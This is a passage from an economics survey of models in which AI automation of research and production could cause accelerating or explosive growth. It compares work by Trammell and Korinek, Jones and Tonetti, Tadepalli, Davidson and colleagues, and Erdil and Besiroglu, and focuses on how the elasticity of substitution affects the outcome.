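If K were proportional to A, the first equation would become Ȧ ∝ A^(1+φ), where ∝ means "is proportional to". As before, a singularity requires an exponent above one, so φ must be above zero. However, capital accumulates out of past output, so K is not exactly proportional to A. To allow for this, divide the first equation by the second:

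dA/dK = K · A^(φ−1) / (s · L)

Move all the A terms to one side and integrate. For φ below 2, A^(2−φ) eventually grows in proportion to K², so K grows in proportion to A^(1−φ/2). Substituting this into the first equation gives

Ȧ ∝ A^(1+φ/2)

The lag in capital halves the extra exponent, but a singularity still requires φ above zero. This agrees with the chapter's proof that the growth rate of A rises at least as fast as A^(φ/2). At φ = 0, growth is exponential. At φ = −2, A rises by the same absolute amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls toward zero.

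In their 2023 review, Trammell and Korinek cited −2 as the estimate for the economy as a whole. If this estimate is right, automating every research task would not be enough to sustain exponential growth, let alone accelerate it, while the number of workers producing goods stayed constant.

With duplicated effort, K^λ replaces K and the condition becomes φ + λ > 1. Whitfill and Wu found the same condition for σ above one. No fixed input limits research for long in either model, because thinking can replace the fixed experiments in Whitfill and Wu's model, and capital, which keeps accumulating, can do every research task in the model of Aghion and colleagues.

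Partial automation can also produce a singularity if σ is exactly one in both production and research. Let a be capital's share in producing goods and b the exponent on capital in research. In Trammell and Korinek's version, the condition is

b/(1 − a) > 1 − φ

If φ = 0.5 and capital's share in production (a) is one third, b only has to exceed one third for a singularity. If φ = −2, capital's share must exceed two thirds, about twice its present level, even when research is fully automated (b = 1). In his annotated copy of the chapter, Charles Jones marks the last step of the original proof as wrong and cites a correct proof by Philip Trammell, so the result stands.

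### Limits that remain after full automation

Aghion and colleagues list several reasons why growth might not explode even if machines could do everything people do. Ideas might run out, and an AI that searches better than people would still be searching the same limited supply. Progress also slows because each generation of researchers has more to learn before reaching the frontier, but an AI might avoid this problem. φ could therefore be higher for AI than for people.

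Some essential tasks may also be hard to improve for physical reasons. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, but thermodynamics limits how much power plants can improve. If the elasticity of substitution σ between computing and power generation is below one, power plants eventually matter more than computers. Jones observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive.

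Nordhaus is more optimistic about physical limits and notes that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the early computers. Better technology can therefore greatly reduce some physical inputs. But computing is a favorable example, because a calculation doesn't inherently require much energy, while melting a ton of steel does.

Incentives could also slow growth. A company invests in an invention because it expects to profit until a better one replaces it. If AI shortens that period too much, companies may stop investing. Aghion and colleagues build a model in which partly automating research slows growth for this reason. The effect depends on markets and patents, so a government or a company that funds research for other reasons could avoid it.

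### Which cases depend on σ

Trammell and Korinek put these results into a common framework and distinguish automating production from automating research. They call inputs with σ above one "gross substitutes". The table lists their main cases.

| What AI automates | Further condition | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | No shortage of natural resources | Accelerates, but output stays finite at every date |
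| Production | Natural resources keep a fixed share of cost | Faster than now, but exponential |
| Research | λ below 1 − φ | Faster than now, but exponential, and only if population grows |
| Research | λ above 1 − φ | Singularity |
| Research | Extra effort cannot raise the growth rate above a fixed maximum | Faster than now, but exponential |
| Both | No shortage of natural resources | Singularity |

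In the production cases, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) matters most. If σ is below one, labor limits output. If it is above one, machines can multiply on their own, and growth accelerates if they also improve. This holds however hard ideas are to find, as long as machines keep improving at some steady rate.

Natural resources weaken the result but don't remove it. Trammell and Korinek put the current share of natural resources in costs below 5%. If that share stays at 5% and capital takes over labor's share, capital's share rises from about 33% to 95%. The long-run growth rate is proportional to 1/(1 − capital's share), so it would rise about 13-fold. If natural resources were complements to everything else, they would eventually limit output, but Trammell and Korinek think this limit is a long way off.

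In the research cases, a high σ lets capital replace researchers, but growth then depends on whether the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), is above one. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for the economy as a whole. At that value, automating research alone would raise long-run growth only from a third to a half of the population growth rate. For semiconductors, they derive a return of about 5, assuming that the industry has not benefited from research elsewhere. They also derive a return above one for software. A singularity is therefore much more plausible in AI research than in research as a whole.

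Automating both production and research removes the condition on φ, as long as natural resources do not limit growth. Output is then proportional to A · K, so capital's growth rate is proportional to A. Even with φ = −2 and λ = 1, A rises with the fourth root of K, so capital grows faster as it accumulates and becomes infinite at a finite date. If natural resources account for 5% of production costs, a singularity at φ = −2 requires an exponent on capital in research above 0.15, which automated research should easily exceed.

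Two of the routes to a singularity do not require any measured elasticity to exceed one. In the Cobb–Douglas case, σ is exactly one, and the exponents on capital determine the outcome. In the task model, σ between tasks can stay below one throughout. Once machines can do every task, capital and labor become perfect substitutes even though the tasks remain complements, so measuring only the elasticity between tasks would not reveal the change.

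### Intelligence and the physical world

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy differently. One sector produces intelligence, meaning work that people or AI can do remotely, and the other does physical work. A CES function combines them:

Y = [τ · P^ρ + (1 − τ) · I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

P is the output of the physical sector, I is the output of the intelligence sector, and τ (tau) is the weight on the physical sector. AI can replace people in the intelligence sector, but physical work still needs people. If σ is below one and P stays fixed, output approaches a limit of τ^(1/ρ) · P as AI increases I. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. In their example of a school, AI could improve the teaching materials, but pupils would still need a classroom and a teacher.

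They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between physical and intelligence work, at 0.6. No one has measured this elasticity, so they use a value from estimates for capital and labor in American manufacturing. With their other baseline values, unlimited AI could raise output to only about 3.2 times its level when AI finished automating the intelligence sector. They also simulate higher values of σ. At about 0.9, the limit is roughly two million times that level, which is too high to matter in practice, and at 1.33 there is no limit.

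As evidence for saturation, Kording and Marinescu point out that very high IQ does not bring proportionate success, that research takes more and more researchers, and that computers added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth. These are signs of diminishing returns, but they do not show that σ is below one, because returns diminish at any finite σ when the other input is fixed. In the earlier laboratory example, 101 times the thinking produced only 31 times the research at σ = 2.

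Kording and Marinescu's model also holds physical technology and the physical capital stock constant, so greater intelligence cannot lead to better robots or more productive factories. Aghion and colleagues model the case where AI first improves itself and then speeds up innovation in physical tasks. If it can keep doing so, growth in the physical sector explodes too. Kording and Marinescu describe well what happens when intelligence grows much faster than anyone can rebuild the physical economy, but their limit is less informative about what happens once rebuilding is under way.

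### From capital and labor to thinking and experiments

The limit on output in these models has the same form as the limit on research effort when experiments are fixed, so the result also applies to research. The measured values of σ do not, because Nordhaus's tests and the estimates of 0.6 or 0.7 concern capital and labor in the production of goods. For the same reason, a rise in capital's share of national income would be very weak evidence about σ between thinking and experiments.

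Aghion and colleagues' model of research is closer to the question, but its scarce input is people. They count running experiments among the research tasks that automation has already helped with, so laboratories and computers are part of capital, which grows as society saves. Fully automating research in this model therefore ends the shortage of researchers, while equipment for experiments keeps accumulating by assumption.

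When σ between thinking and experiments is below one, the condition on φ for a singularity depends on whether the stock of experiments is fixed or grows with output. Suppose thinking is already abundant, so that research effort is proportional to experiments. If the stock of experiments is fixed, a singularity requires φ > 1. If the budget for experiments instead grows with output, and output is proportional to A, the equations for fully automated research apply with K as experiments. The condition is then φ + λ > 1, the same as for σ above one. With φ = 0.7 and λ = 0.6, growth eventually fades in the first case and ends in a singularity in the second.

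Trammell and Korinek raise a similar possibility for research that relies on real-world information. Even many AI researchers as capable as Einstein might need information that comes only from economic activity, such as what workers learn on the job. If this information complements thinking, its supply limits research at any given moment, but that supply grows with the economy. Progress would then depend on economic growth, and the economy probably grows much more slowly than software can improve.

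A larger budget cannot remove every limit on experiments. Trammell and Korinek also describe models in which extra research effort can never raise the growth rate above a fixed maximum, perhaps because some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. A company could buy a thousand times as many chips and still have to wait for one test run to finish before designing the next. In that case, automating research would bring growth closer to the maximum, but it could raise the maximum only if better technology also shortened the experiments or reduced the number that must happen in sequence.

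## How growth can accelerate with an elasticity below one

An elasticity of substitution below one limits research only while the scarce input stays scarce. If the supply of experiments never changes, growth can accelerate forever only when φ is above one, which is unlikely given the record of AI research. But the supply could grow if better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, or if a growing economy buys more equipment. And if the scarce input is human work, AI could take over more of the tasks that still need people.

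### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Whitfill and Wu measure experiments in chips, so in their model a better algorithm supplies more AI researchers but no more experiments. Suppose instead that a company learns to get the same performance from half the compute, both in training a model and in running it. It can then run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort at any σ, so a singularity requires only φ + λ > 1, just as it does when the budget for experiments grows with output.

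Experiments may benefit less than AI labor does. Let the productivity of experimental compute rise in proportion to A^χ (chi), while AI labor rises in proportion to A. At χ = 0 experiments are fixed, and at χ = 1 they keep pace with AI labor. For values in between, experiments are the slower-growing input. If σ is below one, the slower input eventually sets the pace, so F grows in proportion to A^χ. The condition becomes φ + χλ > 1, or

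χ > (1 − φ)/λ

The right-hand side is the threshold that thinking's output elasticity had to exceed for growth to accelerate. In the earlier example, with φ = 0.7 and λ = 0.6, the threshold is 0.5, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency must make experimental compute at least 41% more productive. The table continues that example with a weight of 0.3 on experiments. It shows growth rates as multiples of the starting rate after AI labor has grown 100-fold or 10,000-fold.

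| χ | σ = 0.61, 100-fold | σ = 0.61, 10,000-fold | σ = 0.83, 100-fold | σ = 0.83, 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 1.3 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.76 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| 0.75 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 16 | 4.0 | 16 |

The elasticity matters less as χ rises. After 10,000-fold growth, the growth rate is almost five times as high with σ = 0.83 as with σ = 0.61 if experiments are fixed, but only about 20% higher at χ = 0.75. At χ = 0.5, the threshold between fading and explosive growth, the growth rate levels off at about 3 times its starting value for σ = 0.61 and 37 times for σ = 0.83.

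A single number χ assumes that every improvement in AI labor also helps experiments a little. The two could instead depend on separate techniques, each with its own difficulty:

Ȧ_cog = A_cog^φ_cog · F^λ

Ȧ_exp = A_exp^φ_exp · F^λ

A_cog is the efficiency of AI labor, and A_exp is the efficiency of experimental compute. Research to improve either one depends on the same effort F, which combines the two with an elasticity of substitution σ below one. If A_exp is harder to improve and so grows more slowly, F becomes proportional to A_exp, and A_exp improves at a speed proportional to A_exp^(φ_exp + λ). If that exponent is above one, A_exp explodes through its own feedback, and A_cog, which grows faster, explodes too. If the exponent is below one, the slower growth of A_exp limits both.

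When σ is below one, the full condition for an explosion is that feedback is strong enough in both techniques, meaning that φ + λ exceeds one for each. The only exception is when φ_cog is above one, because AI labor would then explode without any growth in research effort. With λ = 0.6 and φ_cog = 0.7, a φ_exp of 0.5 is enough for an explosion (0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1), although experiments improve more slowly throughout. A φ_exp of 0.3 is too low (0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9). When σ is above one, only one technique needs to meet the condition, because the faster-growing input can sustain research growth alone.

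Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for some experiments more than others. The compute needed to test a small change to a model's architecture or training data should fall about as fast as the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. But some ideas may be worth testing only at the scale of the company's newest model. If the company uses every efficiency gain to make that model more capable rather than to train it with less compute, each test still takes the same fraction of a full training run. The number of tests then depends only on the ratio of research chips to training chips, so χ is zero. The company could avoid this by testing on models of a fixed capability, which take less compute to train every year, provided that the results also apply to stronger models.

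Even at small scale, the two inputs may improve at different rates. Experiments use compute mostly to train models, while AIs doing research use it to run models, and a technique that makes one more efficient may do little for the other. The gap could narrow if experiments increasingly involve generating data with finished models. Outside AI research, χ is probably much lower, because better language models don't speed up processes such as cell division.

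### Feedback through the whole economy

A company with a fixed stock of chips can improve only its software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which several sectors do research and help one another. In the technological feedback loop, better chips run more AI workers, which can improve software, chips and other technology. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and computing. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

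*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, explains the condition for general readers. The condition depends only on labor's share of income, the returns to research in each technology sector, and the fraction of tasks that AI performs in each sector. If that fraction is the same in every sector, the threshold for explosive growth is 13%, and the long-run growth rate has already doubled at 8%.

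A simplified calculation shows how so little automation could be enough. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the tasks in every sector, σ between tasks is one, and AI labor rises by 1%. Research effort then rises by f percent in each sector. In the long run, technology improves by f percent times the return to research, λ/(1 − φ). The estimates cited earlier put this return at about 1 for AI software, 5 for semiconductors and one third for the whole economy.

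- Software improves by f percent and chips by 5f percent, and both gains add directly to AI labor.
- General technology improves by f/3 percent. This raises output by f/2 percent, because higher output also pays for more machines.
- AI does a fraction f of the work of producing goods, which raises output by another f percent.
- If the economy spends a constant share of output on chips, the extra 1.5f percent of output buys 1.5f percent more AI labor.

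The original 1% increase leads to a further increase of 7.5f percent. Growth is explosive if the second increase is larger than the first, so f must exceed 1/7.5, or about 13%. Most of the 7.5 comes from chips. In the published calibration, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in producing goods. The simplified calculation gives a factor of five, so it is only a rough guide to the full model.

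The same arithmetic helps to explain the best-known result of Davidson and colleagues, a simulation that reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. In the simplified version, software research contributes 1, which is exactly the threshold, and the other sectors add 5% of 6.5, for a total of 1.33. Even if the return to software research were 0.83, the lowest central estimate in a comparison by Tadepalli, the total would be 1.16.

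However, this result assumes that σ between tasks is one. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the Cobb–Douglas function rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only humans can do, and that their six-year calculation omits them. The calculation therefore cannot show that growth would explode with σ below one. But the researchers argue that automating new tasks fast enough could overcome the bottlenecks.

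Suppose AI starts with 13% of the tasks and 13% of the cost, and σ is 0.5. If AI labor then grows 100-fold while humans keep the other tasks, AI's share of cost falls to about 0.15%. Another 1% of AI labor now adds only 0.0015% to output, down from 0.13% at the start, and the feedback nearly disappears. To keep its share of cost at 13%, AI would have to be doing 60% of the tasks by the time its labor had grown 100-fold. Automation therefore has to continue to sustain the feedback when σ is below one, whereas automating 13% of tasks once is enough at σ = 1.

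In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that a singularity, where output becomes infinite at a finite date, can occur only if the time needed to go once around the feedback loop shrinks toward zero. In AI research, this "generation time" includes designing, training and testing a system that can then help build the next one. If each generation takes three months, only 24 generations fit into six years, and capabilities stay finite however large each improvement is.

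In the worked example with χ = 1, this soon becomes a problem. If the first doubling of software takes three months, the equation gives a singularity at 16 months. The eleventh doubling must take only 11 days and the twenty-first about 34 hours, which could be shorter than a single test run. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time.

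The idea production function also leaves out the milder acceleration described earlier, in which growth keeps speeding up but never reaches a singularity, as in Ord's example Ȧ = A · log A. Because the idea production function raises A to a fixed power, any growth it produces that stays faster than exponential must end in a singularity.

### Automating the tasks that only humans can do

Tadepalli asks whether AI research could keep accelerating if AI never learns to do all of it. The model has a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips to run AI researchers. Better technology makes AI both more efficient, so each chip does more work on the tasks AI can already perform, and more capable, so humans have fewer tasks left.

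Let u be the share of research tasks that only humans can do. A 1% rise in technology A raises the efficiency of AI labor by η (eta) percent and shrinks u by μ (mu) percent. The share u approaches zero but never reaches it. Growth accelerates without end only if both of these hold:

- Efficiency: λη/(1 − φ) > 1
- Capability: λμ/[(1 − φ)(1 − σ)] > 1

Tadepalli calls the two left-hand sides the efficiency return and the capability return. The efficiency return is the number of times AI labor doubles when cumulative research doubles. With η = 1, the efficiency condition is the familiar φ + λ > 1. The capability return is the number of times the limit imposed by human tasks doubles when cumulative research doubles. As in the task model of Aghion and colleagues, that limit is proportional to (1/u)^(1/(1−σ)).

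This exponent is the only place where σ enters. Halving the human share of tasks doubles the limit if σ is zero and raises it almost sixfold if σ is 0.61. Each automated task helps less when σ is lower, but it always helps. The efficiency condition does not depend on σ because, once human tasks no longer hold research back, effort grows in proportion to AI labor at any σ.

With an elasticity below one, growth can accelerate only if AI becomes both more efficient and more capable. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to humans take up a growing share of the cost and slow everything down. If it only becomes more capable, the same chips must cover more tasks and the supply of AI labor does not grow. Growth therefore depends on the slower of the two improvements.

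### How fast human tasks are disappearing

A company could not easily list every research task and check which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli instead uses the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and leaves out the rest, which came from more training compute.

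Tadepalli next converts a longer horizon into fewer human tasks, using how working time is spread over tasks of different lengths in METR's test suite. For tasks above four hours, the fitted curve (k = 1.31) implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. These figures imply that better software alone removes about 69% of the remaining human tasks every year. Over the same period, staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year.

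At σ = 0.61, the capability return is 3.45, so doubling cumulative research raises the human limit about 11-fold. The condition also holds for perfect complements. The factor 1/(1 − σ) is then one, and the same inputs give

1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 / 0.86 ≈ 1.35

The four numbers are software's share of horizon growth, the growth rates of the horizon and of research staff (both in logarithmic units per year), and k. Even if extra work on some tasks could not make up at all for a shortage on others, doubling research would raise the limit about 2.5-fold, more than the twofold rise that sustained acceleration requires.

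This conclusion depends heavily on k, which Tadepalli fits to only 15 tasks, all between four and 18.5 hours long. If the curve starts at one hour instead, the sample grows to 27 tasks and k falls to 0.52, so each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work. The table shows the capability return in both cases.

| σ between tasks | k = 1.31 | k = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
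| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.61 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.83 | 8.0 | 3.2 |

With the lower k, the capability condition holds only if σ is above about 0.46, so whether growth can keep accelerating depends on the elasticity. METR's tasks are also neater than most research, with a clear scope and automatic scoring, so AI could pass the hour-long ones well before it can do an hour of a researcher's ordinary work.

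The efficiency condition is much closer to failing. Tadepalli's pooled estimate is that AI has become about 2.5 times more efficient each year, though the estimates behind it range from a 9% improvement a year to a 3.2-fold one. The pooled rate is barely ahead of the growth in research staff, so the efficiency return is 1.07. Even if 1.07 is right, growth would accelerate slowly at first. In the long-run formula, each doubling of cumulative research makes growth only about 5% faster.

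To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli runs 200,000 simulations with different inputs. Both conditions hold in 49% of them. In another 37%, only the capability condition holds, so a lack of efficiency prevents the explosion. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, accounts for only 2% of the variance in whether a simulation explodes, compared with 45% for the rate of efficiency progress. The simulations vary σ from 0 to 0.83, and within that range it can affect the outcome only when the capability condition might fail. That condition holds in 85% of the simulations. The 2% figure therefore depends on this model and its inputs, and it applies only to σ between research tasks.

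The model does not include experimental compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Tadepalli says the model covers only how AI labor can replace human labor. If a fixed stock of experiments complemented all this labor, φ would again have to exceed one, however fast AI took over human tasks.

If experiments became more productive with better algorithms, there would instead be a third condition, λχ/(1 − φ) > 1, which is the efficiency condition with χ in place of η. When the efficiency return is 1.07, experimental compute would have to improve at least 93% as fast as AI labor for the explosion to occur.

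### The case for a slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti agree that automation can overcome an elasticity below one, but expect this to take decades. In their model of the whole economy, either capital or labor can do each task, and a company automates a task when machines become cheaper than workers. The tasks are strong complements, with σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti call them "weak links" because the scarcest ones hold back total output.

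With σ this low, unlimited productivity in only some tasks adds little to output. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, and unlimited productivity in all the tasks it now performs would raise output by only 0.9%. If AI did half of all paid work, equal to a third of the economy, with unlimited productivity, output would rise by less than 20%. The same change would raise output by 50% at σ = 0.5 and more than triple it at σ = 0.75.

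History supports the idea that growth comes from automating additional tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, the American private business sector would have missed out on at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, or at least 57% if σ were 0.1. On this account, the scarce input has been getting less scarce for 70 years, yet output per person has grown only about 2% a year.

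To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti assume a constant share of output goes to research. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Ideas are hard to find in this model (φ = −2), and human productivity at each task rises by 0.5% a year. The main question is how much faster machines improve than people, and Jones and Tonetti use two values from the historical data.

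In one scenario, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other scenario, machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

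Whether machines take over the last few tasks makes little difference to growth for a long time. Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which people always keep 3% of the tasks, one in which people's share shrinks toward zero, and one in which machines eventually do everything. In the private-business scenario, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. After that, growth falls back to a low rate in the first future and explodes in the last. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

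The weakest part of the calibration is the history of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in each period. ChatGPT put the automated share in private business at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If tasks had actually been automated half as fast, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The results have also changed between drafts. Income was 19% above its trend by 2060 in the January 2026 draft and 13% above it in the March draft.

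The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks even the computer scenario is too slow. The post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that the fastest growth rate in a later version of the work is 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because they think AI will automate tasks sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

### Which assumptions produce the difference

The models disagree about speed more than about mechanism. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the strength of the feedback is approximately

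Φ ≈ [human productivity growth + x/(1 − σ)] / output growth

x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, growth explodes when Φ is above one. The factor 1/(1 − σ) is the same one that appears in Tadepalli's capability condition, and for the same reason. With σ = 0.3, output growth of 3% and human productivity growth of 0.5%, an x of 1.7% gives a Φ of about 1 for private business, and an x of 4% gives about 2 for computers. The exact values are 0.95 and 2.06.

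| Model | σ between tasks | Automation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | 1 | All software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere | Singularity within six years |
| Tadepalli | 0.61 | AI research loses about 69% of its human-only tasks a year | Explosion in 49% of simulations |
| Jones and Tonetti, computers | 0.3 | The economy loses 4% of its human tasks a year at first | Infinite income shortly before 2060 |
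| Jones and Tonetti, private business | 0.3 | The economy loses 1.7% of its human tasks a year at first | 2.5% growth by 2075 |

With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, Tadepalli's capability return would still be 1.9, well above one. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 and no other change, Φ for private business in Jones and Tonetti's model would rise from about 1 to 1.6, and growth would eventually explode. The 1.6 is only a rough guide, because a full recalibration would change the other inputs too. The elasticity clearly matters for Jones and Tonetti, whose baseline is almost exactly at the threshold, but it cannot account for the gap between 1.7% and 69% of human tasks a year.

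Much of that gap comes from the kind of work. AI researchers do nearly everything on a computer, while Jones and Tonetti's examples of weak links include rewiring a house, running a kindergarten class and calming a patient with dementia at night. AI could take over research tasks quickly and still leave most of these weak-link tasks to people for decades. Tadepalli's rate also comes from about three years of test results, while Jones and Tonetti's comes from seven decades of actual production, in which companies had to build and install the machines as well as invent them. Tadepalli's figure therefore probably overstates how fast AI replaces people, even within AI companies. The historical figure could easily understate how fast a machine replaces people when it is a program that a company can copy overnight.

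An explosion in the models may also take decades to arrive. A simple formula based on Φ = 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2% gives infinite income 23 years after the start of the computer scenario. The full simulation takes about 40 years because people still do many essential tasks at first, and output cannot take off until machines replace them. Davidson and colleagues note that an economy just above their threshold could need many decades to reach a singularity.

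Experiments do not hold back growth in either of the two task models. Tadepalli leaves out the compute for test runs, and Jones and Tonetti fund research with a share of output, so laboratories and equipment grow with the economy. Their acceleration is slow only because people still do some tasks, and a shortage of experiments would slow it further.

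## What the reviews of explosive growth conclude about the elasticity

Three reviews weigh the elasticity of substitution, σ, against other reasons to expect or doubt a sudden rise in economic growth. They cover the whole economy, so σ measures how easily capital can replace labor, or how easily the tasks that make up production can replace one another. The reviews differ more over how much work AI will leave to people, and for how long, than over whether tasks are complements.

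### Replacing labor restarts an old feedback loop

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether explosive growth, defined as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year, could occur before 2100. At 30% a year, about ten times the present rate, the economy would double every two to three years. Davidson wrote the report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss its forecasts of transformative AI.

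The models that Davidson compared give very different forecasts, largely because they treat labor differently.

- Most long-run forecasts take the growth of technology and the workforce as given, often from United Nations population projections. Output can buy more machines, but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less and growth stays close to its present rate.
- Semi-endogenous models explain technology through research, with ideas getting harder to find. Growth then depends on a rising number of researchers and slows as population growth slows.
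- Models of very long-run growth add a feedback loop in which higher output supports more people, who have more ideas. World growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. A curve fitted to this record by David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, reaches infinity by 2047.

The loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they became richer. If AI can do people's work, higher output can buy more labor again. Davidson found that even models designed to explain the steady growth of the past century typically predict explosive growth if capital can substitute "very effectively" for labor. That condition is about the value σ would have with advanced AI, so we can't test it with past estimates.

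One of the main objections Davidson lists is that a few tasks AI cannot do could hold back everything else. In the report's theory, whether they would depends on how fast automation proceeds. If it is fast enough, doubling capital and technology more than doubles output even with no more workers, and growth accelerates. Davidson found some of the objections partly convincing and judged explosive growth plausible but far from certain. According to a later review by Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson's tentative probability was 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI.

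Economists were more skeptical. In a survey that Davidson cites, all of them thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average below 5% a year until 2100. However, the survey included no information about advanced AI or the acceleration of growth before 1900.

Davidson still makes the argument about speed in his 2026 work with Halperin and colleagues. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on how AI affects invention, contrasts that work with Jones's because Davidson and his coauthors allow a singularity despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. However, their 13% threshold assumes σ = 1, which leaves bottlenecks out.

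### How low the elasticity would have to be

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate how strong the bottlenecks would have to be to prevent explosive growth. They count growth as explosive if it passes the same 30% threshold in a single year.

Suppose production consists of many equally important tasks, with σ below one between them. AI takes over all but a fraction f of the tasks and does them in practically unlimited amounts. The people and machines that used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones. Output then rises by a factor of

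f^((1−ρ)/ρ) = (1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

Aghion and colleagues' task model gives the same formula. If people keep 10% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. A factor of ten comes from having more workers on each remaining task, and another factor of ten comes from having fewer tasks that limit output.

The table shows the rise in output for other values. The column for σ = 0.5 was calculated with the same formula, and the others are from Erdil and Besiroglu.

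| Tasks left to people | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89-fold | 400-fold | 36,000-fold | 64 million-fold |
| 10% | 32-fold | 100-fold | 3,200-fold | 1 million-fold |
| 25% | 8-fold | 16-fold | 128-fold | 4,100-fold |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that ρ would have to be below about −2 (σ below about one third) to prevent a massive rise in output. They compare this threshold with a 2020 review by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, which gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labor in the United States. Even with σ at 0.45, output would rise 66-fold if people kept 10% of the tasks.

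But a large rise in output is explosive only if it happens quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu twice consider the case where σ = 0.33 and 25% of tasks are left to people. When discussing people's preference for human-made goods, they say this case could still produce explosive growth if the change took less than a decade, but they later say the same values could quite plausibly prevent it if AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised. Both can be true, because an 8-fold rise takes eight years at 30% a year, and a slower rise would not be explosive.

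The σ needed for explosive growth therefore depends on how long automation takes. The next table uses their formula to show the σ at which growth would average 30% a year over the whole period.

| Tasks left to people | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | any σ | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 25% | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

If automation takes ten years, σ hardly matters unless people keep a large share of the tasks. If it takes 40 years, about the slowest pace Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible, leaving people even 5% of the tasks would keep average growth below 30% for much of the published range of σ.

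Growth would accelerate, however. Suppose AI takes over 5% of the original tasks every year for 20 years, and σ is 0.5. Output grows by 11% in the first year and 23% in the eleventh, and growth passes 30% in the thirteenth. In the nineteenth year, when the human share of tasks falls from 10% to 5%, output quadruples. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore doubt that slow automation could prevent explosive growth if AI eventually does everything. If the same process took 80 years, growth would not reach 30% until people did only a tenth of the tasks, so explosive growth would depend on whether AI could do that last tenth.

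### What the large numbers assume

The formula assumes unlimited AI labor, which Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge exaggerates the gains. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. If each task AI takes over instead received 100 times its former input, and people kept 10% of the tasks, output would rise 30-fold at σ = 0.33, 53-fold at σ = 0.5 and 76-fold at σ = 0.87. With unlimited AI labor, output at σ = 0.87 would rise about 49 million-fold. σ therefore matters far less with a realistic amount of AI labor than it does in the first table.

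The formula also assumes that everyone whose work AI takes over moves to the remaining tasks. If they cannot, the rise in output is only

f^(1/ρ) = (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ))

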